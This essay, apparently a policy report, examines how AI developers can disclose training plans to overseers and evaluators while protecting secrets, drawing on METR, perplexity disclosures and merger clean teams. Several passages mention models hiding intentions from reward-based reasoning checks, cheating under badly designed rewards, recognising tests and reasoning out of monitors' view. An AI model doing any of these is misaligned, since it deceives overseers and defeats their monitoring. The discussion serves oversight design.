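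Several answers about whether a figure exceeds a threshold can also together reveal the figure itself. Someone who can choose the thresholds can find any whole number from 1 to 100 with seven yes-or-no questions, by halving the range each time. If anyone besides the overseer will see the answers, the developer and the overseer should fix the thresholds in advance.

For training methods, written answers to questions often work better than numbers. An overseer might ask, "Does any reward depend on what the model writes in its reasoning?" The answer matters because a model that loses reward for stating bad intentions may learn to hide them. A rival would gain little from a yes or no. But the overseer has to think of the right question and rely on the developer to answer honestly. It can reduce the risk of a false answer by choosing a few answers afterwards and asking to see the parts of the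 plan that support them.

When several developers take part in one review, the evaluator can also report a fact without naming the developer it concerns. METR offered this option to the four companies in its pilot in early 2026. A group that small provides little anonymity, because each company can rule itself out and has only three candidates left.

### Releasing information later

Suppose rivals would discover a method on their own T months after the developer did. If the developer releases the method t months after discovering it, the developer gives away at most T − t months of its lead, and may give away less because rivals need time to put the method to use. If t is greater than T, it gives away nothing.

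The developer has to guess T, and using an average can understate how much a release helps rivals. Suppose rivals are equally likely to need 4 months or 12. A release after 6 months saves them nothing in the first case and 6 months in the second, or 3 months on average. Using the average T of 8 months would put the saving at only 2. A cautious developer would wait the full 12 months. T also shrinks if the developer advertises the method's results in the meantime, as OpenAI did with o1.

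A developer can delay disclosure to the public and to auditors who check afterwards whether it kept to its plan. But an overseer who has to judge a training run needs the information before the run starts, so the developer can control only what form the information takes and who reads it.

### METR's tiers of recipient

A developer can present the same line of a plan in a different form to each reader. METR published a preliminary proposal, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, in June 2025. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary, METR wants developers to disclose more about their training processes and the abilities of internal models, including models they never release. Where publication would reveal too much, a developer could share the information with government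 bodies or outside researchers, or through a trusted intermediary.

A developer might give a government the exact size of a training run, give researchers a range, and tell the public that the run was below a threshold. An intermediary could read the whole plan and pass on only its conclusions.

METR also recognises that disclosure can discourage developers from looking for risks. A company that must report every alarming result has a reason to run fewer tests. To counter this, an overseer can ask for a list of planned tests at the start and later ask what happened to each one.

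The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed tiers for a narrower purpose. Its *Issue Brief* divides the results of biological safety tests into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those the company keeps to itself. Results are shared more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe. That caution makes sense for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, but the same rule would let a developer keep almost any part of a capability plan private by expressing doubt.

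### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave away with their perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI voluntarily published an outcome that developers had long guarded closely. The figures concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To measure how well it does so, researchers take text the model hasn't seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Over N tokens,

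loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 4 means the model predicts about as well as someone choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wanted developers to agree on limits that each would stay within until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He admitted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Twelve days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's figures in return.

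| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The capability scores that 机器之心 reports come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Readers can't compare the two companies' losses directly, because each company uses its own test data and units. This partly protects both companies, as a ratio does, because outsiders can see the shape of each curve but can't tell whose pretraining is better.

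Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, inferred from the shape of the curve alone that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Many people thought in early 2025 that pretraining was reaching its limits, so a rival that had cut back its pretraining research now has a reason to resume it. Pachocki also gave the range of loss, about 0.68 to 0.70, in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). But neither company explained how it had lowered its loss, and a rival would still have to find that out.

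The main advantage of loss for an overseer is that a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and forecast it even earlier. Kaplan agrees that loss is a useful research tool, but he has three objections to using it as a limit.

His first point is that loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found a similar pattern in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If that holds for closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

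Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. It could change how it ends pretraining, for example, or test on text in an unfamiliar format. But to report a worse capability score, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

The last objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it.

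These objections to a limit count for less against showing the figures to an overseer. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's release and hoped other companies would follow. But a forecast of loss alone gives an overseer a rough minimum for what the model will be able to do and no maximum. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists what else Kaplan would track: capability after all training, the model's ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are also outcomes, so a developer could add them to a plan without describing its methods.

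### Sorting a ten-line plan

The following plan and its marks are invented. Suppose a developer intends to train a model next spring and has to prepare a version of its plan for its overseer.

| Line of the plan | Helps overseer | Helps rival | What the overseer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the last run | 3 | 2 | A range, adjusted for line 3 |
| 2. Data is 40% code, 35% web text and 25% machine-generated | 2 | 3 | Answers about dangerous content |
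| 3. A new method gets the same result with 30% less compute | 1 | 3 | The effect only, as part of line 1 |
| 4. Reinforcement learning uses 4,000 exercises and a new scoring rule | 3 | 3 | The full rule, for a few readers, and a sample of exercises |
| 5. Loss should fall by 4% and the capability score rise by 7 points | 3 | 2 | Both figures; the public gets them after launch |
| 6. There is a 30% chance of crossing the threshold for automated AI research | 3 | 1 | The full line |
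| 7. Staff start using the model on 10 June; outside tests end on 24 June | 3 | 1 | The order and the two-week gap |
| 8. Monitors cover 80% of internal use; a list of blind spots follows | 3 | 1 | The coverage; the list goes only to people testing the monitors |
| 9. The chief scientist can pause the run and tells the board within five days | 3 | 0 | The full line |
| 10. Launch is on 1 July, at a lower price, for law firms | 0 | 3 | The heading only |

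The developer has to combine lines 1 and 3. A run with three times the compute, using a method that needs 30% less, is equivalent to 3 ÷ 0.7 = 4.3 times the last run, so an overseer given only the raw figure would underestimate the jump. The developer could instead report "four to five times the last run, counting better methods", which shows the overseer the size of the jump without revealing to a rival how much came from the new method. A statement that the run is below 10²⁶ operations would be true but nearly useless to the overseer.

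The proportions in line 2 matter little for safety, but the overseer needs to know whether the data includes, say, detailed work on dangerous viruses, and whether anyone filtered it. The developer can answer both questions without revealing the proportions.

Someone outside the company has to read the full scoring rule in line 4, because no summary can replace it. If the rule rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, the fault may lie in a detail that the developer hasn't noticed and so wouldn't mention in an answer. For the 4,000 exercises, the overseer can pick 50 and judge the rest from those, though it may miss a rare fault. If 1% of the exercises are faulty, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them.

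The overseer needs both forecasts in line 5, the loss for pretraining and the score for the finished model, because of the weakness that Kaplan describes. Line 6 would help a rival very little, since it contains no method. But publishing it immediately might prompt other developers to hurry, so the full line should go to the overseer and not yet to the public.

According to line 7, employees will use the model for two weeks before the outside tests end, and line 6 gives a 30% chance that the model will be able to automate AI research. That gap alone is reason for the overseer to object, and the objection is stronger because a fifth of that use will go unmonitored (line 8). Details of what goes unmonitored would be far more useful to an attacker than to a competitor, so a developer that rated only commercial harm would release them too freely. Developers should separately mark lines that could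 help an attacker.

The developer can show overseers line 9 word for word. It shows that the board learns of a pause after it happens, and it has no rule for when the chief scientist decides to continue but others think he should stop.

The overseer can see only the heading of line 10, "Launch". It first gave the line a 0, since a launch plan is mostly about prices and customers. But line 7 made it think about timing, so it asks how long the developer has allowed for fixing whatever the outside tests find before the launch. The developer has allowed one week after the tests end, so the overseer raises its mark from 0 to 2. The overseer could do this only because the developer had listed the headings of the lines it withheld.

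## Choosing who may see the plan

Even after careful editing, someone outside the company has to read some lines of a capability plan in full, such as the scoring rule for reinforcement learning. That person has to understand those lines, judge them honestly and keep them from rivals. Honesty and secrecy need separate checks, because one personal tie can threaten either. An evaluator who owns Anthropic shares has a reason to go easy on Anthropic. When reviewing OpenAI, the same evaluator has a reason to be harsh, or to leak information that would help Anthropic.

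A developer can easily test candidates' competence. It can give them an old plan for a model already on sale, choosing a plan whose problems were discovered later, and count how many of those problems they find.

### Outside boards and expert panels

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. They don't approve training runs or releases. Under the safety policy Anthropic adopted in 2024, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made those decisions, then sent them to the board and the trustees with the supporting reports. A trustee who disagreed could object, or help choose different directors later. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

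The trustees' other jobs caused difficulty early on. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left within months to avoid a conflict with its policy work. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so a former trustee of one developer now helps govern its rival. Nothing suggests that he has passed on anything he learned as a trustee, and that information is now more than two years old.

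OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power, because it can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. Transluce will give the committee the unredacted findings of its pilot and can bring it disputes over access. But the committee is part of the Foundation's board, and nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI. The exceptions are Christiano and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. A director on both boards has to weigh any delay against the revenue it would cost.

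Members' jobs in the AI industry teach them about the field but can also give them a commercial use for what they read. When OpenAI took its managers off the committee in September 2024, the remaining members included Kolter, a professor who had co-founded the AI security company Gray Swan, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora. Quora's Poe service offers models from several developers.

The expert panel in the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had a much narrower task. If OpenAI declared that it had reached artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), the panel would have to verify the claim. Verification could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030. The panel had no power to stop OpenAI from training or releasing a model, but its verdict would have been very valuable to one of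 the two companies. When the companies announced the panel, they didn't name its members or explain how they would choose them. A panel with only one question to answer needs to see less of the plan. This one would have had to examine OpenAI's best models, but wouldn't have needed the schedule or most of the training methods.

Part-time boards and panels depend heavily on what managers show them. To check it, they need people who can spend weeks with the systems and staff, and those people are more likely to learn something a rival could use.

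### The test US courts use

Courts face a similar problem when companies sue each other, since each side's lawyers may need the other's secrets to argue the case. In *U.S. Steel v. United States* (1984), an appeals court rejected a trade court's decision to bar U.S. Steel's in-house lawyers from seeing other producers' confidential information simply because they were employees. It held that a judge should look at what each lawyer does, especially whether the lawyer takes part in "competitive decisionmaking". This means advising on the client's decisions, such as prices or product design, using similar information about a competitor.

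The test applies even to honest people, because someone who has seen a rival's design can't reliably forget it when choosing between two designs the next day. *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010) concerned this risk among patent lawyers. Deutsche Bank feared that its opponent's lawyer would read its secret documents during the lawsuit and later write patent claims to cover what was in them. The court said that a lawyer who only handles paperwork poses little risk, while one who decides what a patent application should cover may pose a lot. It also said that financial records rarely help anyone write a patent, but plans for an unreleased product might. Any ban on patent work has to fit the risk in what information triggers it, which activities and subject matter it covers, and how long it lasts.

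A professor who advises a rival developer on which training methods to try fails the test, even if she does so for only two days a year. If she instead reviews the rival's biological safety tests, she could probably read a plan's training methods without much danger, because she has no part in the decisions they would improve. So the developer sharing the plan should ask for the subject of her consulting as well as the client's name. It should also ask about her research group, because its members may be about to join a rival.

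An evaluator that sells products is harder to classify. Apollo Research, for example, sells a monitoring product called Watcher. If an Apollo employee learns where OpenAI's monitors fail and then helps decide what Watcher should detect, they are taking part in a competitive decision, even though Apollo doesn't train frontier models. An evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping its embedded staff out of product design. This is easier with 100 employees than with 20, because in a small organisation the same few experts tend to do both jobs.

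A researcher who is looking for a job at a developer may pass the test now but fail it a month later. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of the evaluators in METR's October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. That raises a concern about leniency, whereas talks with Google would have raised a concern about Anthropic's secrets reaching a rival. Evaluators therefore need to tell both their employer and the developer when job talks begin, because by the time they accept an offer they may already have read material that makes them valuable to a rival.

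After overseers leave, they usually face a cooling-off period, during which they may not work for a rival or on competing projects. The four parts of the Deutsche Bank test are a good guide to writing one. For example, someone who has read a new method for scoring a model's attempts might agree not to work on reinforcement learning for 12 months, but could join a rival's security team at once. The period should last about as long as the secret is likely to keep its value. California, where many of these organisations are based, voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, so a complete ban on joining a rival may be unenforceable there. A promise from the hiring company to keep the person off certain projects may be more useful, provided the developer whose plan they saw can check that it is kept.

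### When a rival uses the same adviser

Developers may worry about a shared evaluator even if its staff break no rules. A company that wants to issue shares or bonds faces a similar problem, because it has to tell its investment bank about its plans, and the bank may also advise a competitor.

Asker and Ljungqvist (2010), in *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets*, studied how companies in the United States chose banks between 1975 and 2003. Companies avoided sharing a bank with others in their industry, but only when they competed to sell the same products. This suggests that they feared leaks to competitors, because other reasons for using different banks, such as a bank's limited staff, should apply whether or not the companies compete.

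Asker and Ljungqvist also used mergers between banks, which changed who shared a bank without the clients choosing it. They found that companies' desire to avoid sharing a bank with rivals substantially affected how much they invested, so some companies may give up profitable projects because the adviser they need also serves a rival.

Daniel Aobdia also found, in a 2015 study of auditors in the *Review of Accounting Studies*, that companies with more proprietary information to protect were less likely to share an auditor with a rival, even though a shared auditor would know their industry better. Auditors are the closer comparison for AI evaluators because they examine a client's records on behalf of outsiders and don't help it raise money.

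Both studies measure what clients did because they feared a leak, and neither shows that banks or auditors leaked anything. Fear alone could lead a developer to refuse a voluntary review, so a voluntary scheme that requires every company to use the same evaluator might lose some of them. But the fear can't be overwhelming in AI, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's pilot in early 2026.

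### One evaluator or several

In that pilot, the four companies gave METR non-public information about their models' abilities, their internal use of AI and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked each which of its facts could be made public, and then published a joint report. A shared evaluator can also compare developers' claims. If one developer says its monitors catch 90% of bad behaviour and another says 60%, the first may still have the worse monitors if it used an easier test. Only somebody who has examined both can tell.

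But an evaluator that compares developers could let slip to one what it learned at another. If it works with k developers, there are k × (k − 1) possible routes for a leak, since each one's information could reach any of the other k − 1.

| Arrangement for four developers | Pairs that somebody can compare | Routes from one developer to another |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator for all four | 6 | 12 |
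| Two evaluators, two developers each | 2 | 4 |
| Four evaluators, one developer each | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator could better protect developers' plans by limiting what the people who compare them see. It could assign a separate team to each developer and let a small central group compare only outcomes, such as test scores and incident counts. Only the separate teams would see the training methods. The central group would sometimes miss the reason for a difference and would have to send a question back to the teams. Dividing the work among several evaluators doesn't reduce the number of possible leaks per comparison, because information can still pass in either direction between any two developers that someone can compare.

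To see how theft differs, suppose each evaluator has a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year. If four developers use separate evaluators, the chance that thieves get at least one plan is about 4%. If they share one evaluator, the chance is only 1%, but the thieves get all four plans, so the average number stolen is the same. A shared evaluator could still be safer by spending four security budgets on one set of defences, although it would also be a more attractive target. In either case, the risk that an employee leaks a plan grows with the number of people who read it.

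### Rules about money and conflicts

Evaluators and developers disagree about whether an independent reviewer may take a developer's money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging a market rate, as evaluators do in older industries. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from any developer it expects to evaluate. METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it accepts large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it caps the share of its revenue from commercial AI developers at 10%.

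| | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators should have no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it | Expects expertise in frontier models and in how tests go wrong |
| OpenAI | Covers Transluce's computing costs but pays no fee | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |
| METR | No fees; free access and tokens | Reduces conflicts where it can and publishes the rest |
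| Transluce | No payment for its OpenAI pilot | OpenAI approves each embedded person |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees, whatever the result | Excludes anyone with a financial interest in the developer |

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture seems to conflict with Anthropic's own rule. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, even though Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but its evaluators might still hesitate to damage a relationship that matters to the rest of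 the firm.

OpenAI has the right to approve Transluce's embedded staff. This right has a legitimate purpose, because a developer needs to know who is entering its offices and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. However, a developer could also use it to keep out its most persistent critics. An evaluator can discourage this by asking for written reasons for each rejection and publishing how many people the developer turned down.

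Many evaluators also report their working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman finds several gaps in it. Its employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses a consultant who finished last month or an employee who has just resigned. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also cites an economist who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention the economist's recent job there.

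The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic could likewise truthfully answer "No" to the employment question. But METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is how Bak-Coleman knew of them. This suggests that the form requires less disclosure than at least some of the evaluators who use it provide.

AEF-1 also bars a developer from controlling the evaluator that examines it. It doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose any equity a competitor holds in it. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over it. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.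 He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks more like contract work than oversight, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. That makes its independence from OpenAI less important and its ties to Anthropic more important, because researchers who help to debug a training run learn a lot about how it works.

Rules from other fields need adapting before AI evaluators use them. American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing product discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on it. That rule protects the vote from bias, but it would not keep a capability plan secret, because the expert would hear the plan during the discussion.

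### The dispute over METR

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR had already said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have to withdraw, and that METR would probably fail the same standard.

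Gyges also thinks METR is too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and that the free tokens amount to payment, since they are the main product AI companies sell. Gyges objects to METR's other funding too, though its link to Anthropic is indirect. Investors in Anthropic are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation whose former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient paid for a programme at RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient intended the money for METR but admits having no proof. Finally, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot cut off its regulator.

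Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the complaint to the whole field. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks whether the public would trust an environmental inspector with similar links to oil companies. He also quotes METR's conflict-of-interest policy, under which staff should consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

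METR's finances resolve part of this objection. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The RAND grant is about a seventh of that, so METR could probably risk offending the people behind it. METR's dependence on the tokens is more serious. It needs some of them to test models at all, but it also uses some for its own research and engineering, and would otherwise have to pay for those. It could remove much of the objection by accepting tokens only for evaluations.

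METR's publications give a mixed picture. METR was open about Anthropic's redactions in October and has publicly disagreed with the company. But METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, though METR approved the final text. The list of past assessments in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also supports Gyges' point about access. METR examined models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement, because anyone can download them, but relied on partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic for its work on their models.

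Gyges argues most convincingly against the claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that embedded evaluators have a precedent in bank supervision. METR has been more modest about its own role, saying in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim that it had audited any model or was providing meaningful oversight. METR's critics and supporters often seem to be arguing about two different jobs, restraining a developer and informing the public.

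Few qualified reviewers lack social ties to developers, and this is the best reply to the complaint about those ties. A reviewer needs experience to see how a model might exploit a scoring rule, and most people get that experience by working at a frontier developer or alongside its staff. The field is so small that Christiano, who has held posts at OpenAI, at Anthropic's trust and in government, also founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew. A rule that excluded everyone with a former employer or close friend in the industry would leave reviewers whom developers could easily mislead. Accenture can recruit and train people from outside this circle, but it has stronger commercial reasons to please a developer than METR does.

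So few people can assess the plan that it is justifiable to use some who have ties to developers, but they shouldn't judge their own conflicts of interest. The friendships Gyges describes could also lead people at METR to leak one developer's secrets to another, since METR now works inside OpenAI as well. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. This seems practical because finding out who has lived with whom, or who is discussing a job, requires no knowledge of AI, so the review wouldn't take up the time of the few people who can assess the plan.

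## Clean teams: keeping secrets between companies that compete

Companies that plan to merge face much the same problem as a developer and its overseer. A buyer has to study the other company's prices, costs and research before it commits to the deal. But if the deal falls through, the buyer will know a competitor's secrets. The usual solution is a clean team, a small named group that is allowed to read the sensitive files but can give its own company only filtered reports.

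### Why merging companies can't just open their files

Until a merger closes, competition law treats the two companies as independent rivals. A company that knows its competitor will raise prices in March has little reason to cut its own in February, and customers pay more even if the merger never happens. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, described this danger in staff guidance in 2018.

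One of its examples is the closest to a capability plan because it concerns future products. The chief executives of two hair-transplant companies repeatedly told each other about upcoming products, minimum prices, discounts and expansion plans. The FTC let their merger go ahead but charged one of the companies over the exchange, which it found had no legitimate business purpose.

The FTC took a harder line with two makers of welded aluminium tubes, challenging both their merger and their exchange of information. The companies had shared current and planned prices for individual customers in two markets with very few suppliers. The FTC thought the damage could have been greater and longer-lasting if they had abandoned the deal, since each would have gone on competing while knowing the other's prices. The guidance mentions no fine in either case.

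### The procedure, from first file to last

Intertek's *Clean Team Agreement* (2026) shows how companies put such advice into practice. Intertek, a British company that tests and certifies products, drew up the agreement in May 2026 with EQT, a private equity firm that was thinking of buying Intertek. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), EQT's offer in June valued Intertek's shares at about £9.5 billion. EQT controls other businesses, so the agreement covers any that compete with Intertek.

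The owner of the information first marks what only the clean team may see. The owner can mark anything that isn't public, is commercially sensitive and might influence the other side's competitive strategy, including prices, current bids, and unannounced research programmes and their results. The FTC advises companies to share as little as each stage requires, because there may be many bidders at the start and only a few at the end. A second agreement from the same deal, published by Intertek (2026), restricts some files further, to outside lawyers, economists and other advisers.

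Each side then lists its members and their jobs. People who work on pricing, sales, marketing or research in an area where the companies compete may not join, except in rare cases that both sides approve in writing. This rule resembles the courts' test of competitive decision-making, but it is based on a person's job. Either company can object to a new member, but if it doesn't respond within 12 hours, it is taken to have consented. Every employee on the team confirms in writing that they accept the rules.

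Clean team members read the files in a data room, usually a secure website that logs who opened what. The FTC recommends blocking people from downloading or emailing the files. It also wants lawyers to check each new file against those already in the room, because a reader may be able to work out a secret by combining two documents that are harmless on their own.

A member who wants to tell colleagues about a finding must first send a draft to their company's outside competition lawyers. The lawyers delete details or combine them into averages until the text is no longer sensitive. A team that has read 40 customers' contracts might report only that the target charges 6% less on average. Facts that can't be made safe this way stay inside the team.

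If the deal fails, the members have 10 working days to return or destroy the files, apart from legally required records and automatic backups. The FTC suggests that they also destroy their own analysis, since a spreadsheet built from secret prices can reveal as much as the prices. For the next 12 months, Intertek and EQT must keep the members out of commercial jobs that would have disqualified them from joining the team. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Clean Team Confidentiality Agreement* (2024), from the sale of a British investment company, sets a minimum of six months for this restriction and extends it for as long as the information could still affect competition.

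### Altice and Omnicare

In December 2014 the telecoms group Altice agreed to buy PT Portugal, a competitor. The European Commission approved the deal in April 2015, but in April 2018 it fined Altice €124.5 million for taking control before getting permission, an offence known as gun jumping. Altice had asked for and received detailed figures on revenue, costs, profit margins and future promotions, according to the law firm Noerr, and the companies had not set up a clean team or any other safeguard.

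Altice might have been fined much less for the exchange alone. It had also obtained a veto over some of PT Portugal's decisions and intervened in others, such as the choice of a network supplier. A committee of national officials that advised the European Commission agreed that the exchanges "contributed" to Altice's influence. On appeal, the courts cut the total fines to about €115 million. Eubelius' *Practices that M&A dealmakers should avoid* reports that the EU's highest court agreed that the exchange had contributed to the offence. The court excused one of Altice's interventions, its opposition to a television channel for dogs, because Altice had been protecting PT Portugal's reputation.

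Careful handling of pricing data helped the defendants in *Omnicare v. UnitedHealth*. UnitedHealth and PacifiCare, two American health insurers, negotiated a merger in 2005. Omnicare, a pharmacy company that supplied institutions, had contracts with both and accused them of using the merger talks to conspire against it. In January 2011 a federal appeals court ruled for the insurers. They had shared only "generalized and averaged high-level pricing data, policed by outside counsel", which suggested that each had acted independently.

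According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2011), the court was concerned that strict limits on information could discourage useful mergers, but that having no limits would let companies fix prices under cover of merger talks. Winning was still slow and expensive. The ruling came more than five years after the merger agreement, and Robins Kaplan, which defended UnitedHealth, counted 62 depositions, a dozen expert reports and millions of pages of documents.

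### How Apple's licence terms reached Samsung

Courts use a similar barrier when competitors sue each other. In a patent case between Apple and Samsung, a court order allowed Samsung's outside lawyers to read Apple's confidential licence agreements with companies such as Nokia, but barred them from showing the terms to Samsung. In March 2012 a junior lawyer at Samsung's outside firm, Quinn Emanuel, failed to black out all the terms in an expert's report.

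The firm put the report on a file server and emailed more than 90 Samsung employees instructions for opening it. Over the following months the terms reached more than 200 people who had no right to see them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2015). In December a more senior lawyer sent the material out again. Nokia heard about the leak in June 2013, about 14 months after the original mistake. According to Fortune (2013), a Samsung executive told Nokia's head of intellectual property that he knew the terms and quoted them to prove it.

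According to the law firm Finnegan, the judge found Samsung's explanations weak but wasn't persuaded that Samsung had used the report in its negotiations with Nokia. He excused the first mistake as an accident and treated each later delivery to an unauthorised person as a violation. The ABA Journal reports that he ordered Samsung and Quinn Emanuel to pay Nokia and Apple about $2 million, whereas MacRumors (2014) had reported that he penalised only the law firm. Either way, the money covered legal fees and didn't compensate anyone for the loss of the secret.

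Following the FTC's later advice would have limited the damage, because if the server had admitted only named people, forwarded instructions would have been useless to everyone else. Nobody knows how often clean teams leak, because courts see only the leaks that somebody discovers and can afford to sue over.

### A protocol for reviewing a capability plan

With some changes, the same procedure would suit a review of an AI developer's plan. The protocol below is a proposal for a team of six evaluators, and its time limits are suggestions.

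1. The developer marks each line of the plan for the evaluator's whole staff, for the clean team or for two named readers. The rule for pausing a training run needs only ordinary confidentiality. The clean team can read the forecasts, and two people can read the scoring rule for reinforcement learning. If the evaluator thinks a mark is too strict, an outside lawyer chosen by both sides decides within five working days.
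2. The evaluator names the six and lists their other clients, recent employers and current job talks. The developer has five working days to object in writing, and silence counts as consent. The 12 hours that Intertek and EQT allowed would be too short to check all this.
3. The evaluator leaves out anyone who advises a rival on training, designs a product that the plan could improve or is currently reviewing a rival's plan.
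4. The team reads the plan on the developer's machines and keeps its notes there. The outside lawyer holds the log of who opened which file. If the developer's managers held it, they could see which passages worried the team and prepare their answers.
5. The team writes its findings as answers to safety questions that both sides agreed in advance. The lawyer checks the draft together with an engineer from the developer who already knows the secrets, because a lawyer may not notice that a harmless-looking sentence reveals a method. The engineer can ask the team to remove the method but not the conclusion. A second person then checks every redaction.
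6. Afterwards the team deletes its notes, and the lawyer keeps a sealed copy of the plan and the analysis. A merger team can destroy everything, but an overseer may need to reopen the file after an accident or compare the forecasts with what happened.
7. For 12 months after last opening the files, members don't work for a rival on the subjects they read about.
8. Anyone who discovers that material has gone astray tells both sides the same day, so that they can recover it before it spreads.

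The evaluator depends heavily on the two people allowed to read the most restricted lines. If they disagree about whether the scoring rule encourages deception, the other four can't settle the question without seeing the rule. The agreement should therefore let a third person, approved by both parties at the start, read it if the first two disagree.

### Where the comparison with mergers breaks down

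A company learns little from a rival's two-year-old price list, but a training idea stays useful until rivals find it or something better, and a person can remember it as a single sentence. Intertek's agreement applies the same 12-month restriction to research results, so companies in mergers evidently accept this risk. But a single research idea probably matters less to a testing business like Intertek than to an AI developer.

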